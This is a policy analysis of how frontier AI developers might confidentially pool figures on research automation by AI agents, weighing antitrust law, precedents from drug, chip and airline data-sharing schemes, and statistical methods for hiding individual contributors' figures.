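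Developers would want strong legal protection before they handed over candid figures. Existing US law provides models for most of it.

| Protection | What it would prevent | Existing US model |
|---|---|---|
| Use for statistics only | Regulators using a company's answers against it | The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act |
| No release under freedom of information law | Rivals requesting a company's answers | The same act |
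| Criminal penalties | Staff leaking answers | The same act, with up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| Immunity for the company's own copy | Plaintiffs getting the form from the company | The law governing the Census Bureau |

In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), an antitrust dispute, the Supreme Court let the FTC demand a paper company's file copies of its census forms, even though the Census Bureau had to keep the originals confidential. Congress made companies' own copies immune the following year. The immunity covers only the form, so plaintiffs could still seek the research records that a developer used to complete it.

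OpenAI has proposed that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measure recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's plan, including comparable transparency reports, depend on unspecified steps. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that CAISI also tests new models before release. A developer might therefore be less candid with CAISI than with a separate statistical office. General federal law limits the release of trade secrets but does not guarantee that the government will use them only for statistics.

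A guarantee of that kind would also limit what the government could do in an emergency. If one developer reported that agents had taken over nearly all its research, the statisticians could not warn a safety regulator about that company. They could publish only the combined rate, in which the change might be hard to see. If there were too few developers to hide each one's answer, they could publish nothing. A regulator that needed to act on individual figures would have to collect them separately, under a law that allowed it.

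Even reporting to a statistical agency would not remove the economic risk, because developers could use the agency's totals to monitor a secret pacing agreement, as cartels have done with other industry totals. But the developers would not control the definitions or the publication dates, and a court could not treat their compulsory reports as evidence that they had agreed to share information.

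## What do industry bodies pool, and under what rules?

If no government collects speedup figures, developers could pool them through an industry body. The leading developers already have one, the Frontier Model Forum, but it handles information about safety, not research speed. Drug companies, chipmakers and airlines run older schemes for pooling data, and those of the drug companies include measures of research productivity.

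### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum as a nonprofit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information with one another, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
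- threats, such as a group that is trying to break into a developer's systems
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon or to act autonomously

The members' technical experts and lawyers spent a year working out the scope of the agreement, which also restricts what a member may do with the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a member may use a rival's report of a jailbreak to test its own safeguards, but not to build a better product.

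Frontier Model Forum members exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols in the first year, according to the Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum now wants to try sharing with other frontier companies. SpaceXAI, a defendant in the Buist lawsuit, is not a member.

Since at least April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, meaning distillation that violates a company's terms of service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The information mostly concerns how outsiders misuse the models, so it reveals little about how the three companies compete. Deciding together how to respond would be riskier, because an agreement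 to refuse service to certain customers could amount to a boycott. That may be the antitrust concern that kept members from discussing countermeasures.

The Forum does not appear to collect speedup figures or to have proposed collecting them. The closest thing in its agreement is "model autonomy". A test showing that a model can run experiments without help might count as a capability of concern, but a speedup figure describes a company's research and not just its model. Even if the agreement covered speedup figures, its permitted uses would let a developer use a rival's figure to improve its safety tests, but not to find out whether its own coding agents were falling behind.

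The May brief distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The Forum's system was not designed for ordinary business statistics such as a quarterly speedup figure, which is neither an incident nor a vulnerability that another company could fix.

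The Frontier Model Forum's public documents are also little help to anyone drafting antitrust rules for a pool. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but neither the update nor the brief explains how. Neither shows whether lawyers attend the exchanges, or whether people who decide release dates can see what rivals have shared.

### Drug companies compare their research productivity

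Drug companies have pooled data on their research for more than 25 years. One scheme belongs to CMR International, a subsidiary of the data company Clarivate. About 30 companies took part in 2019, including around 80% of the 20 biggest spenders on drug research, according to *Trends in clinical success rates and therapeutic focus* (Dowden and Munro, 2019). Munro wrote in Clarivate's *Record new drug approvals* (2019) that the members accounted for about half of the world's spending on innovative drug research.

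Members report how long each stage of a project took, whether the project moved forward, and, if it didn't, why they ended it. They can also submit costs. According to Clarivate's *Centre for Medicines Research*, CMR checks and standardizes the data, then combines it in a database that hides which company supplied what. In return, members get online tools for comparing themselves with the rest of the industry, overall or for one type of disease or drug. Clarivate also sells pooled results at a listed price of $26,750.

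Some results from the database are public. Dowden and Munro used it to show that drugs entering the last stage of clinical trials had a 49% chance of reaching the market in 2010–2012 and a 62% chance in 2015–2017, while the chance for drugs entering the first stage stayed below 10%. Nobody could have learned this from one company's record, and the article identifies no company's results. A pooled report on AI research would likewise aim to show industry-wide trends without revealing any one developer's figures.

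CMR calculates a success rate as the share of projects that moved forward, out of all those that left a stage of testing during a three-year period. It excludes projects still in progress. AI developers would have to agree on similar details. For example, OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If another developer counted them as failures, its agents would look worse even if they were equally good.

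Another scheme, the Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum, is closer in size to a possible AI pool. It had 13 members in 2012, including Pfizer, Roche and Novartis (KMR Group, *Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum's 15th Anniversary*, 2012). The members ran the forum, but KMR, an outside firm, helped them define the measures, collected the data and presented the results without names. KMR publicly reported that the success rate in drug development had fallen from 6.1% to 3.3% since 2008.

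KMR now belongs to WCG, a clinical trial services company. WCG's *Benchmarking & Performance Management* offers clients their "precise rank" among their peers, and its *R&D Insights & Analytics Report* (2024) covers research spending per approved drug. Details like these worry competition authorities, and the Agri Stats settlement bans rankings altogether.

Even so, neither scheme seems to have faced a reported antitrust case. Rosch (2011), in *Antitrust Issues Related to Benchmarking and Other Information Exchanges*, reviewed the main US cases on benchmarking while serving as an FTC commissioner, and none concerned drug research. The absence of cases is encouraging for AI developers because the drug schemes collect costs as well as success rates. It doesn't establish that the schemes are lawful, though, and enforcers may never have looked at them closely.

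Pooling data is also safer in drug research than in AI research. In 2012, a new drug took more than 13 years to research and develop, so a company could do little in the next few months with its rivals' average success rate. Companies must also disclose many of their clinical trials. AI developers, by contrast, release new models several times a year, and outsiders see little of their research. CMR's three-year periods would also be too long for AI agents, which improve quickly.

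A university could run a pool instead of a commercial firm. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development says it surveys drug companies and publishes only combined results, but may give participants private reports comparing them with the industry. If an AI pool published a single average, developers wouldn't need private reports, since each could compare its own figure with the average. The university would then have no confidential product to sell, and everyone would get the results at the same time.

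### The semiconductor roadmap

Chipmakers shared their expectations about the future, which are more sensitive than past results. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association began a national technology roadmap, and associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan later helped make it international. Engineers from chipmakers, equipment suppliers, universities and government laboratories met in working groups to agree on what chips would require over the next 15 years. The roadmap listed technical targets for each year, such as the size of the smallest features on a chip, and marked those that nobody yet knew how to reach. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016, and the engineering association IEEE runs a successor.

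The roadmap's participants contributed their technical judgment and did not have to submit company results, so the organizers had no individual figures to hide, and anyone could read the finished document for free. The organizers stressed that it was a technical assessment and took no account of commercial plans for particular products.

The main argument for the roadmap is that it coordinated suppliers. A chip factory needs equipment and materials from many companies, all ready at about the same time. A machine that prints smaller patterns will sell poorly if the chemicals it needs arrive three years later. With a shared timetable, each supplier could invest with more confidence that the others would be ready too.

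The same timetable may have affected the pace of competition among chipmakers. The 1994 edition forecast chips with 180-nanometer features in 2001, but the 1997 edition moved the date to 1999. A chipmaker that saw the new date had reason to think its rivals would meet it, and so to try to match or beat them. Suppliers also prepared for the earlier date, which made it easier to meet. It is hard to tell how much the forecast itself sped up progress, because chips had been improving steadily for decades before the roadmap existed and the new date partly reflected progress that companies had already made.

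A roadmap could also slow an industry down. If every company thinks the shared date is soon enough, none has to hurry. Companies that deliberately chose a late date and expected one another to keep to it would have a pacing agreement, even if they called it a forecast.

AI developers would therefore take a large risk if they jointly forecast when agents will do most of their research. Their justification would also be weaker than the chipmakers'. Suppliers of chips and data centers need to know how much computing power developers will buy, and a research automation rate would do little to help them predict that.

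A pooled report would cover only past results, but developers could still turn its trend into a target. If the average task success rate rose by ten points a quarter, a developer might treat ten points as the minimum it had to achieve. The organizer could avoid making this worse by not publishing a forecast, but readers could still make their own.

The roadmap also became less useful as the industry consolidated. Around 20 companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but only four did by 2016. Those four could plan directly with their suppliers, so they had less to gain from planning in public. A handful of AI developers would be similarly tempted to plan in private.

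### Airlines pool their safety data

In 1996 two airliner crashes in the United States killed 340 people, and the government and the airlines began working together on a plan to reduce fatal accidents. Their work led in 2007 to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS). It started with seven airlines and now lists 45, along with many smaller operators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it.

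Airlines contribute recorded flight data and safety reports that their crews file voluntarily. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, protects the data and removes identifying details. According to ASIAS, a board of government and industry members decides which studies MITRE may carry out, and participants receive the results. Participants can also compare their own safety record with the whole industry's.

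An early study examined why pilots approaching airports near mountains were getting too many terrain alarms. Rosenkrans (2009), in *Common Cause*, reports that the pooled data linked part of the problem to minimum altitudes that the FAA had set badly. An airline studying only its own flights would not have discovered this. The FAA expected that a package of fixes could eliminate more than 98% of the unnecessary alarms.

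Comparing airlines was harder than expected. MITRE's analysts and 22 airlines first had to agree on what counts as an unstable landing approach. One criterion was descending at more than 1,500 feet per minute for at least three seconds while below 500 feet. Southwest Airlines then spent longer than planned checking that it was measuring the same things as the other airlines, because aircraft types, warning systems and data quality differed. Airlines struggled to count alarms consistently, and AI developers will probably find it even harder to agree on when an agent has completed a research task unaided.

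Southwest had the same reason to take part that a developer would. Its own data showed that its approaches were getting safer, but not whether they were already very safe or still needed much improvement.

Removing identities also limited the analysis. In a study of collision warnings, analysts could not match a pilot's report with the recording of the same flight. In 2015 the participants agreed to let analysts combine data on individual flights. According to ASIAS, a 2021 study of faults in landing guidance signals would have been impossible without that change. An AI pool could also start with a single average and add detail once its contributors trusted it, but any detail that helped them learn about one another would raise the antitrust risk.

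ASIAS is a good model for handling confidential data but a poor guide to competition law. Passengers rarely choose an airline by how often its collision alarms go off, so the data reveals little about how airlines compete. Confidentiality serves mainly to reassure crews and airlines that nobody will punish them for what they report, as Business Aviation Insider notes, and less to hide results from rivals. The airlines also meet regularly to discuss safety problems and practices. Developers would need to be more careful about such meetings, because research speed is central to how they compete.

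The program also reports mainly to its participants. In 2009 it kept its results within its board and a joint government and industry safety team, and considered releasing more detail only after the team had finished its recommendations. A pool of speedup figures that did the same would leave the public uninformed and lose the legal advantage of publishing results to everyone at once.

### Which trade-body safeguards would work for AI developers?

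Trade associations usually have a lawyer approve the agenda and attend meetings between competitors. Members keep to the agenda, somebody takes minutes, and the lawyer stops any discussion of prices or future plans. If the association collects data, an outside firm normally handles it so members never see one another's answers.

The Justice Department accepted safeguards like these in 2007, when a group of small trucking companies wanted to compare operating costs. As Rosch recounts, a third party would publish only national averages, and companies outside the survey would also see them. The minimum of five contributors and the three-month delay were much the same as in Statement 6. But the department noted that trucking had many competitors and was easy to enter. Frontier AI has few competitors and is very hard to enter, so the same safeguards might not be enough.

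Two US arrangements between small numbers of large companies are more relevant. In 1984 the FTC let General Motors and Toyota, then the world's largest and third-largest carmakers, build small cars together in California. It restricted what they could tell each other about prices, costs, forecasts and marketing plans, and let them discuss designs only as far as the project required. They had to keep records of other exchanges and report on them. The FTC removed these restrictions about a decade later, after new competitors had entered the market.

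In July 2020, Delrahim (2020), then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, answered a request from six drugmakers, including Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and GSK, that wanted to share manufacturing information for COVID-19 antibody treatments. The companies promised not to exchange prices or production costs, or to discuss whether to deal with particular customers. Each would decide independently whether to invest in more capacity, and the exchange would be temporary, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) explains. These promises suit a small group better than a rule requiring a minimum number of contributors, because they limit what the companies discuss and do.

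| Safeguard | Would it work for a handful of AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Lawyer present, fixed agenda, minutes | Yes, though it cannot control conversations outside the meeting |
| Outside firm handles the data | Yes, if it never hints at how one contributor compares with another |
| No discussion of future plans | Yes, but the ban must cover release dates, computing budgets, hiring and the right pace of research |
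| Each company decides independently | Yes, but this is harder to prove when a few companies watch one another closely |
| Records of all contacts | Yes, and cheap to do with so few companies |
| Limited duration | Partly, since outsiders want figures for many years, but a yearly legal review is possible |
| At least five contributors and a three-month delay | Possible, but gives weaker protection than in an industry with many companies |

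The ban on discussing plans would be the hardest rule to follow, because the researchers who define the tasks often know what their company will automate next. The organizer could hold the technical meetings before it collects any data, and let an outside expert draft the definitions. After that, the contributors would not need to meet. A developer that didn't understand a question could ask the organizer, which could send the same answer to everyone.

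Avoiding meetings would also remove one of the factors that counted against the oil companies in *Todd*. The companies won a ruling in 2008 because the plaintiffs' skills were not all specific to the oil industry, and settled the following year for an undisclosed sum. The litigation had lasted 12 years by then, according to Rosch, so rules that prevent a lawsuit can be better for companies than a successful defense.

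None of these safeguards stops a developer from submitting a false figure. US consumer protection law might help a little. The FTC accused Intel of failing to tell benchmarking organizations that its software made rival processors look slower, and Rosch concluded that misleading such an organization can be illegal if customers rely on its results when they buy. A developer that inflated its success rate could face a similar complaint, but only if customers used the pooled report to choose a model.

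The Frontier Model Forum could probably adopt all these rules, and it already has secure systems and its members' trust. But some members are discussing a slowdown, and it would be easier to keep the pool separate from those talks if a university or statistics firm with no other role in the industry ran it.

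## Can an average hide each developer's figure when there are only a handful?

Even if a pool's organizer keeps every contributor's answers confidential, the result it publishes can reveal them. An average protects five contributors much better than two, unless the membership changes or some contributors publish their own numbers.

Suppose five developers, A to E, tell a university what share of their research tasks agents complete unaided. Their rates are 20, 30, 40, 46 and 64%, and the university publishes the mean, 40%.

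### What one average reveals

Developer D, at 46%, can work out from the 40% average that the five rates add up to 5 × 40 = 200. It subtracts its own rate and finds that the other four add up to 154, an average of 38.5%. D then knows that it is ahead of its rivals on average, but it can't tell that E is well ahead of it, because rates of 38, 38, 39 and 39 would also add up to 154.

*Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) measures how much an average salary reveals about one contributor. The target is better protected when there are more "spectators", meaning contributors other than the target and anyone trying to work out the target's figure. When D investigates E, the spectators are A, B and C. If all the figures vary independently and follow the same bell curve, an average with *n* spectators removes ½ log₂((*n* + 1)/*n*)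 bits of uncertainty about the target. With three spectators, that is only about 0.2 bits. If D's guesses about E's rate were typically off by 15 points before D saw the average, they would typically be off by 13 afterwards.

Baccarini and colleagues calculated that the loss stays below 5% of the original uncertainty with at least six contributors who aren't investigating one another, and below 1% with at least 25. Once D starts investigating, the example has only four such contributors, and the loss is about 7% on similar assumptions. Five developers are slightly too few by this standard, though the 5% limit is arbitrary.

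A bigger problem is that rivals already know things about one another. If D can guess the rates of A, B and C to within about 3 points each, it can work out E's from the average to within about 5. An average therefore gives the least protection to a secretive developer whose rivals are open.

Averages also reveal more near the ends of the scale, so they would protect each developer's figure less as research approached full automation. If the mean of the five rates reached 96%, the rates would add up to 480. No developer could then be below 80%, because the other four cannot add up to more than 400.

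Extra statistics can reveal more than the average alone. Suppose the university also publishes the median (40%), the lowest rate (20%) and the highest (64%). B, at 30%, can subtract these three and its own rate from the total of 200 and find that the remaining developer is at 46%. B then has all five rates and only has to guess which rival has each of the other four.

### When a member leaves or publishes its own number

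Suppose E leaves the pool and the other four report the same rates next quarter. The mean falls from 40% to 34%, and anyone who saw both averages can work out E's rate: 5 × 40 − 4 × 34 = 64%. A new member's rate can be worked out the same way when it joins.

In practice, the other four developers' rates would also change between quarters, so the subtraction would give only an estimate of E's old rate. Someone who expects each of the four rates to rise by 10 points, and is typically wrong by 3, can still get within about 6 points of it. If the organizer recalculates last quarter's mean without E so that readers can compare the same four developers across quarters, it accidentally makes the subtraction exact again, because both versions of that mean cover the same quarter.

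When an average is repeated within a short time, Baccarini and colleagues recommend keeping about half the contributors and replacing the rest with new ones. Five frontier developers cannot do this, because there are hardly any comparable developers to replace them.

Members can also expose one another's figures by publishing their own. The table shows what happens if they publish one by one, starting with D.

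| Developers that have published | What everyone can calculate | What A can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| None | All five average 40% | The other four average 45% |
| D | The other four average 38.5% | B, C and E average 44.7% |
| D and E | The other three average 30% | B and C average 35% |
| C, D and E | A and B average 25% | B is at 30% |
| B, C, D and E | A is at 20% | Nothing new |

A developer that wants to keep its figure private loses protection when other members disclose theirs. OpenAI already publishes success rates. If it and one other member published figures that followed the pool's definitions, the remaining three would have about as much protection as in a pool of three. Two members that secretly told each other their rates could also calculate the average for the other three, without the others knowing.

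Withholding the average when too many members publish their own figures works only if they publish before the organizer releases it. The organizer could reduce the risk of later publication by releasing its report some weeks after members normally publish.

### Rules on the number and size of contributors

Under the withdrawn safety zone in the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996), a statistic needed at least five contributors, none with more than 25% of the weight. A plain average of five developers meets both conditions, since each has a weight of 20%. With four developers, each would have 25%, which is within the weight limit, but there would be too few contributors.

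The university might prefer to weight the rates by computing power, since automation at the largest developer probably matters most for the pace of the field. Suppose E has 40% of the group's computing power, D has 20%, B and C have 15% each and A has 10%. The weighted mean is 47.3%, and the pool fails because E's share exceeds 25%. The limit makes sense here because a 20-point jump in E's rate would raise the weighted mean by 8 points and the plain mean by only 4, so E would be much easier to spot.

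The minimum of five also happens to protect E when it leaves, because the university could not publish an average of the remaining four. But it would not protect a sixth member that left. Suppose the pool also included developer F, at 52%, making the mean 42%. When F leaves, the mean falls to 40%, and anyone who has both averages can calculate F's figure as 6 × 42 − 5 × 40 = 52. Both averages satisfy the numerical limits. The 1996 policy also had a general condition that recipients must not be able to identify any one contributor's data, but somebody would have to notice the problem to apply it.

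Statistical agencies face similar risks when they publish totals for industries with a few large companies. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* describes three kinds of rule for Ireland's statistics office. The first sets a minimum number of contributors. The second, a dominance rule, blocks a total if its *n* largest contributors supply more than *k*% of it. The antitrust limit on weight is therefore a dominance rule with *n* = 1 and *k* = 25. The third, the p% rule, blocks a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within *p*%.

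Suppose five developers spend $50 million, $40 million, $5 million, $3 million and $2 million a month on AI agents for research, and the agency wants to publish the total of $100 million. The second-largest spender can subtract its own $40 million and work out that the largest spends at most $60 million. That is 20% above the true figure, so a 25% rule blocks the total, while a 15% rule would allow it. The agency needs to check only this pair, because the second-largest has the most to subtract and the largest is the easiest to estimate closely. In general, the total fails if everyone outside the top two contributes less than *p*% of the largest figure. Here they contribute $10 million, which is less than 25% of $50 million, or $12.5 million.

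A dominance rule can miss this danger. An agency that withheld a total only when one company supplied more than 60% of it would have published this one.

Agencies often keep the value of *p* secret, because knowing it helps someone estimate a contributor's figure more accurately. If the developers had spent $45 million, $40 million, $7 million, $5 million and $3 million, the total would pass the 25% rule. But if the second-largest spender knew the rule, it could infer that the three smallest together spent at least a quarter as much as the largest, which would lower its highest possible estimate for the largest from $60 million to $48 million. A pool would struggle to keep its rule secret, since prospective members' lawyers would want to read it before their clients joined.

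The automation rates pass the p% rule easily, because D can work out only that E's rate is at most 154%, which is useless. But the rule assumes that D knows nothing about A, B and C except that their rates are not negative. A stricter version allows for what D already knows. If D can already estimate each of those three rates to within 15%, its combined error is at most 13.5 points, so it can estimate E's rate to within about 21%. A 25% rule would then block the average. To apply this version, the organizer has to judge how much the members know about one another, and they have no reason to disclose that.

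### Computing an average without seeing the figures

Developers may not want even a university to see their answers. Secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods, lets several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its input hidden. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the city and local employers to close wage gaps, adopted it because no outside body was willing to hold companies' raw salary data.

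Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016) explain the system in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*. Each company adds a random number, called a mask, to its figure and sends the masked figure to Boston University. It also sends the mask, encrypted so that only the council can read it. The university adds up the masked figures. The council adds up the masks and subtracts their total from the university's to get the true total.

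The five developers could do the same:

| Developer | True rate | Random mask | Masked rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 517 | 537 |
| B | 30 | 88 | 118 |
| C | 40 | 902 | 942 |
| D | 46 | 340 | 386 |
| E | 64 | 655 | 719 |
| Total | 200 | 2,502 | 2,702 |

The organization that receives the masked rates gets a total of 2,702, and the one that receives the masks gets 2,502. The difference is 200, so the mean is 40%. The Boston software picks masks from an enormous range, and its sums start again from zero after a maximum, like the hours on a clock, so a masked figure reveals nothing about the true one. But the two organizations could recover everyone's figures if they worked together, so contributors have to trust them not to.

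The Boston system has worked on a large scale. In 2017 it covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the area's workforce. The 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organizations and found that women earned 88 cents in base pay for every dollar men earned, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Massachusetts has since adopted the technology for wage reports that employers must file by law, as Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* describes. A government could likewise require developers to report their automation rates and use the technology to collect them.

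However, secure computation hides only the inputs. Contributors can still infer whatever the result implies, and *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* points out that this "acceptable leakage" also occurs when a trusted third party does the calculation. If E left the pool, anyone could still calculate that its rate was 64%. The Boston system required at least five contributors, but as of 2016 its designers had not formally measured how much the results revealed.

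Hidden inputs also make mistakes hard to find. If E typed 0.64 instead of 64, the mean would drop from 40% to about 27%, and nobody could tell whose entry was wrong. In 2018 nine Boston companies used a version of the system to report their business with minority-owned suppliers, and one company's figure was too large for the software. The team fixed the problem without seeing any of the figures, but learned that this one was above about 4.3 billion. Software can reject impossible entries but can't detect a plausible lie, so an outside evaluator that already works inside a developer could check the figure before the developer submits it.

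*Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (Talviste, 2015) describes how Estonia's association of technology companies tried this kind of pool. The association decided in 2010 to collect members' profits, labor costs, staff numbers and other confidential figures. Three member companies hosted the servers, but one person administered all three and could have reconstructed the members' figures. The association ran the system twice in 2011, then switched to a more open method because its board saw no need for the extra privacy. AI developers may care more about secrecy than the Estonian companies did, but they might also decide that a university they trust is good enough.

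Secure computation would not make an illegal exchange legal either. The graphite cartel's shared calculator was a crude version of the same thing.

### Adding random noise

Differential privacy protects contributors by adding random noise to the published result. The organizer chooses a number, *ε*, that limits how much any one contributor can affect what readers see, and a smaller *ε* gives more privacy. If one developer's rate changed to any other value, the probability of any given result could rise or fall by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, which is about 2.7 when *ε* = 1.

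This guarantee holds no matter what readers already know. Even if four of the five developers published their rates, a reader who subtracted them from the noisy total would get only a noisy estimate of the fifth.

The added noise severely distorts the mean of a small pool. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and has long tails. Its standard deviation is √2 × *Δ*/*ε*, where *Δ* is the most that one contributor could move the result. A rate can be anything from 0 to 100%, so one of five developers can move the mean by up to 20 points. With *ε* = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 points. The true mean is 40%, but the university would publish a number below 20% or above 60% more than a third of the time, and a negative number about 7% of the time.

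With more contributors, each one affects the average less, so the noise can be smaller. Reducing the noise's standard deviation to 2 points at *ε* = 1 would require 71 contributors, far more than there are frontier developers.

The organizer could relax the guarantee, but with five contributors it would need an *ε* of about 14 to reduce the noise to 2 points. One developer's figure could then change the probability of a result by a factor of more than a million, so the formal guarantee would be nearly worthless. The organizer could instead treat any rate below 20% as 20% and any above 70% as 70%. This would halve the noise to 14 points, which is still more than OpenAI's success rate rose in a typical quarter of 2026.

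Repeated reports weaken the protection because readers can average out the noise. Under the simplest accounting, the values of *ε* for successive reports add up. A pool that published quarterly with a total *ε* of 1 for the year would have to use 0.25 for each report, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise to about 113 points.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to their statistics. The two agencies must prefer "coarsening", such as rounding, grouping or publishing ranges, and may withhold values only as a last resort.

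APDU (2026), an association of public data users, objects that the order leaves the agencies with two of the crudest methods. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that losing a useful tool does not remove the conflict between accuracy and confidentiality. Both objections matter more for census tables than for a pool of five developers, where noise would ruin the result anyway. Mather (2026) says more generally in *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* that no method is best for every statistic.

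### Publishing less detail

Coarsening suits a small pool better because the organizer can control exactly how much precision it gives up. If the university rounds its averages to the nearest whole number, a published 40 could be anything from 39.5 to 40.5, and a published 34 anything from 33.5 to 34.5. A reader who subtracts to find E's rate multiplies these rounding errors by five and four, so E's rate could be anywhere from 59.5% to 68.5%, a range nine times as wide as the rounding unit. If the university rounds to the nearest five, it publishes 40 and 35, and E's rate could be anywhere from 37.5% to 82.5%.

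The main alternatives also give up some information:

| Remedy | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish six months late | Developers' current rates, if they are changing quickly | Half a year of warning |
| Publish a ten-point band, such as 40–50% | E's exact rate when it leaves, since readers learn only that it is above 40% | Changes within a band |
| Publish only whether the average rose or fell | The level of every developer's rate | The size of the change |
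| Publish a three-year average | Short-term changes, since a 20-point jump by one developer for one year adds only 1.3 points | Nearly all information about recent progress |
| Add seven smaller developers, each at 10% | The large developers, whose weight falls from 20% to about 8% each | Focus on the frontier, since the mean drops to 22.5% |

Delaying the report doesn't stop readers from working out E's rate of 64%. A longer delay makes that rate a poorer guide to E's current position, but it does the same to the average. At OpenAI's pace in 2026, a report seven months late would have shown only half the current success rate. Delay also makes the report less useful for policing a pacing agreement, but only if the delay is long enough for a developer to benefit from cheating.

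Reporting only the direction of change hides the most about individual developers, but it can mislead readers. When E leaves and the mean drops from 40% to 34%, the university would report a fall even though no developer's rate had fallen. It could avoid this only by comparing the same members in both periods. The public also could not tell a rise of one point from a rise of twenty, the difference that matters most for an early warning. Developers that had secretly agreed to hold their rates steady would lose much less information than the public, because any rise would suggest that someone had cheated.

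Averages over several years suit drug research better than AI agents, which change quickly. Publishing averages for overlapping periods also risks revealing the mean for a single year. If readers know the means for 2024 and 2025, they can calculate the mean for 2026 from the 2024 to 2026 average.

Adding contributors would help if they were similar to the existing ones. Adding smaller developers helps less if everyone already knows roughly how little they automate, because a rival can estimate each one's figure and subtract it from the total. Even so, the extra contributors make rounding more effective. With 12 contributors and whole-number rounding, a reader trying to work out a departing member's rate could only narrow it to a 23-point range, instead of a nine-point one.

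For a handful of developers, ten-point bands seem the best compromise if the organizer also controls changes in membership. It could admit new members only once a year and skip a report if a member leaves. Bands would lose the least detail when progress was fast. If the average rose by ten points a quarter, roughly OpenAI's pace in 2026, the published band would change every quarter. At two points a quarter, the band could stay the same for more than a year, but such slow growth would also be less urgent to report.

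## Would pooling remove the commercial cost of disclosure?

A pooled average can still cost its contributors money even if nobody can work out any one developer's figure from it, because rivals, suppliers and governments can act on what they learn about the field. Some contributors would lose more than others, which affects who would join and how honestly they would report.

### What the average hides and what it reveals

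In the earlier example, the five developers, A to E, have automation rates of 20, 30, 40, 46 and 64%. The average of 40% hides that E is ahead, how large its lead is and what methods it uses. But it shows that agents at one or more developers complete at least 40% of research tasks, because at least one must be at or above the average. A series of averages shows how fast the field is moving. Each member can also use its own rate to calculate the average of the other four, which is 45% for A and 34% for E, and compare itself with them.

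Knowing that something is possible can be valuable even to a company that doesn't know how to do it. Suppose A could spend $10 million on software that lets agents run its experiments. A will earn $30 million if the agents are good enough and nothing if they aren't. If A puts the chance of success at 25%, the expected return is $7.5 million and it doesn't invest. If A raises its estimate to 60% after seeing the average, the expected return is $18 million and it goes ahead. E then loses part of its lead, although A never learned who was leading. Separate averages for each type of task would help A more and hurt E more.

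The loss is smaller if somebody has already shown what is possible. OpenAI has published a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, so rivals would learn little about what agents can do from a pooled average of 40% on similar tasks. They would learn more from an average of 60%, because at least one developer would have to be well ahead of OpenAI's published rate.

| Reader | With every developer's figure, it could | With only the average, it can still |
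|---|---|---|
| Pool members | Respond to their closest rival | Compare themselves with the rest, then speed up or relax |
| Developers outside the pool | Do the same | Learn what is achievable |
| Suppliers of chips and computing power | Charge more to the developer that gains most from them | Expect higher demand and raise prices for everyone |
| Investors | Move money from slow developers to fast ones | Revalue the whole industry |
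| Regulators | Act against the fastest developer | Tighten the rules for everyone |

Suppliers may react even if they never see the pooled data. *The Perils of Sharing Information in a Trade Association* models retailers that buy from a single manufacturer and pool their sales forecasts. When the manufacturer knows the pool exists, it sets its wholesale price more aggressively, which makes the retailers less willing to share. Automation rates are a much weaker guide to demand than sales forecasts, so the effect on chip prices would probably be small.

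Investors can't tell from the average which developer to back, but they can ask each one whether it is above average. E would want to answer. Once E has published its 64%, investors know that the other four average 34%, so D has a reason to publish its 46% too. C and B then face the same pressure. *Information sharing in oligopoly*, Currarini and Feri's survey of the economic theory, describes this kind of unraveling among firms that want rivals to know their costs are low. Unraveling may not happen if outsiders are unsure whether a firm has the information, but everyone knows that a pool member has a figure. Developers might still stay silent if they expected a high rate to attract regulation.

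A regulator that sees only the average might impose new rules on the whole industry. Pooling would then shift some of the cost of disclosure from E, whose rate is the most alarming, to A, which automates the least.

Pooling seems most useful for figures that no company would publish alone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) rates staff surveys and benchmark results as low in sensitivity, computing's share of research spending as moderate, and how computing power is divided among uses as high. It recommends that governments develop confidential reporting for the last two, potentially as industry-wide aggregates.

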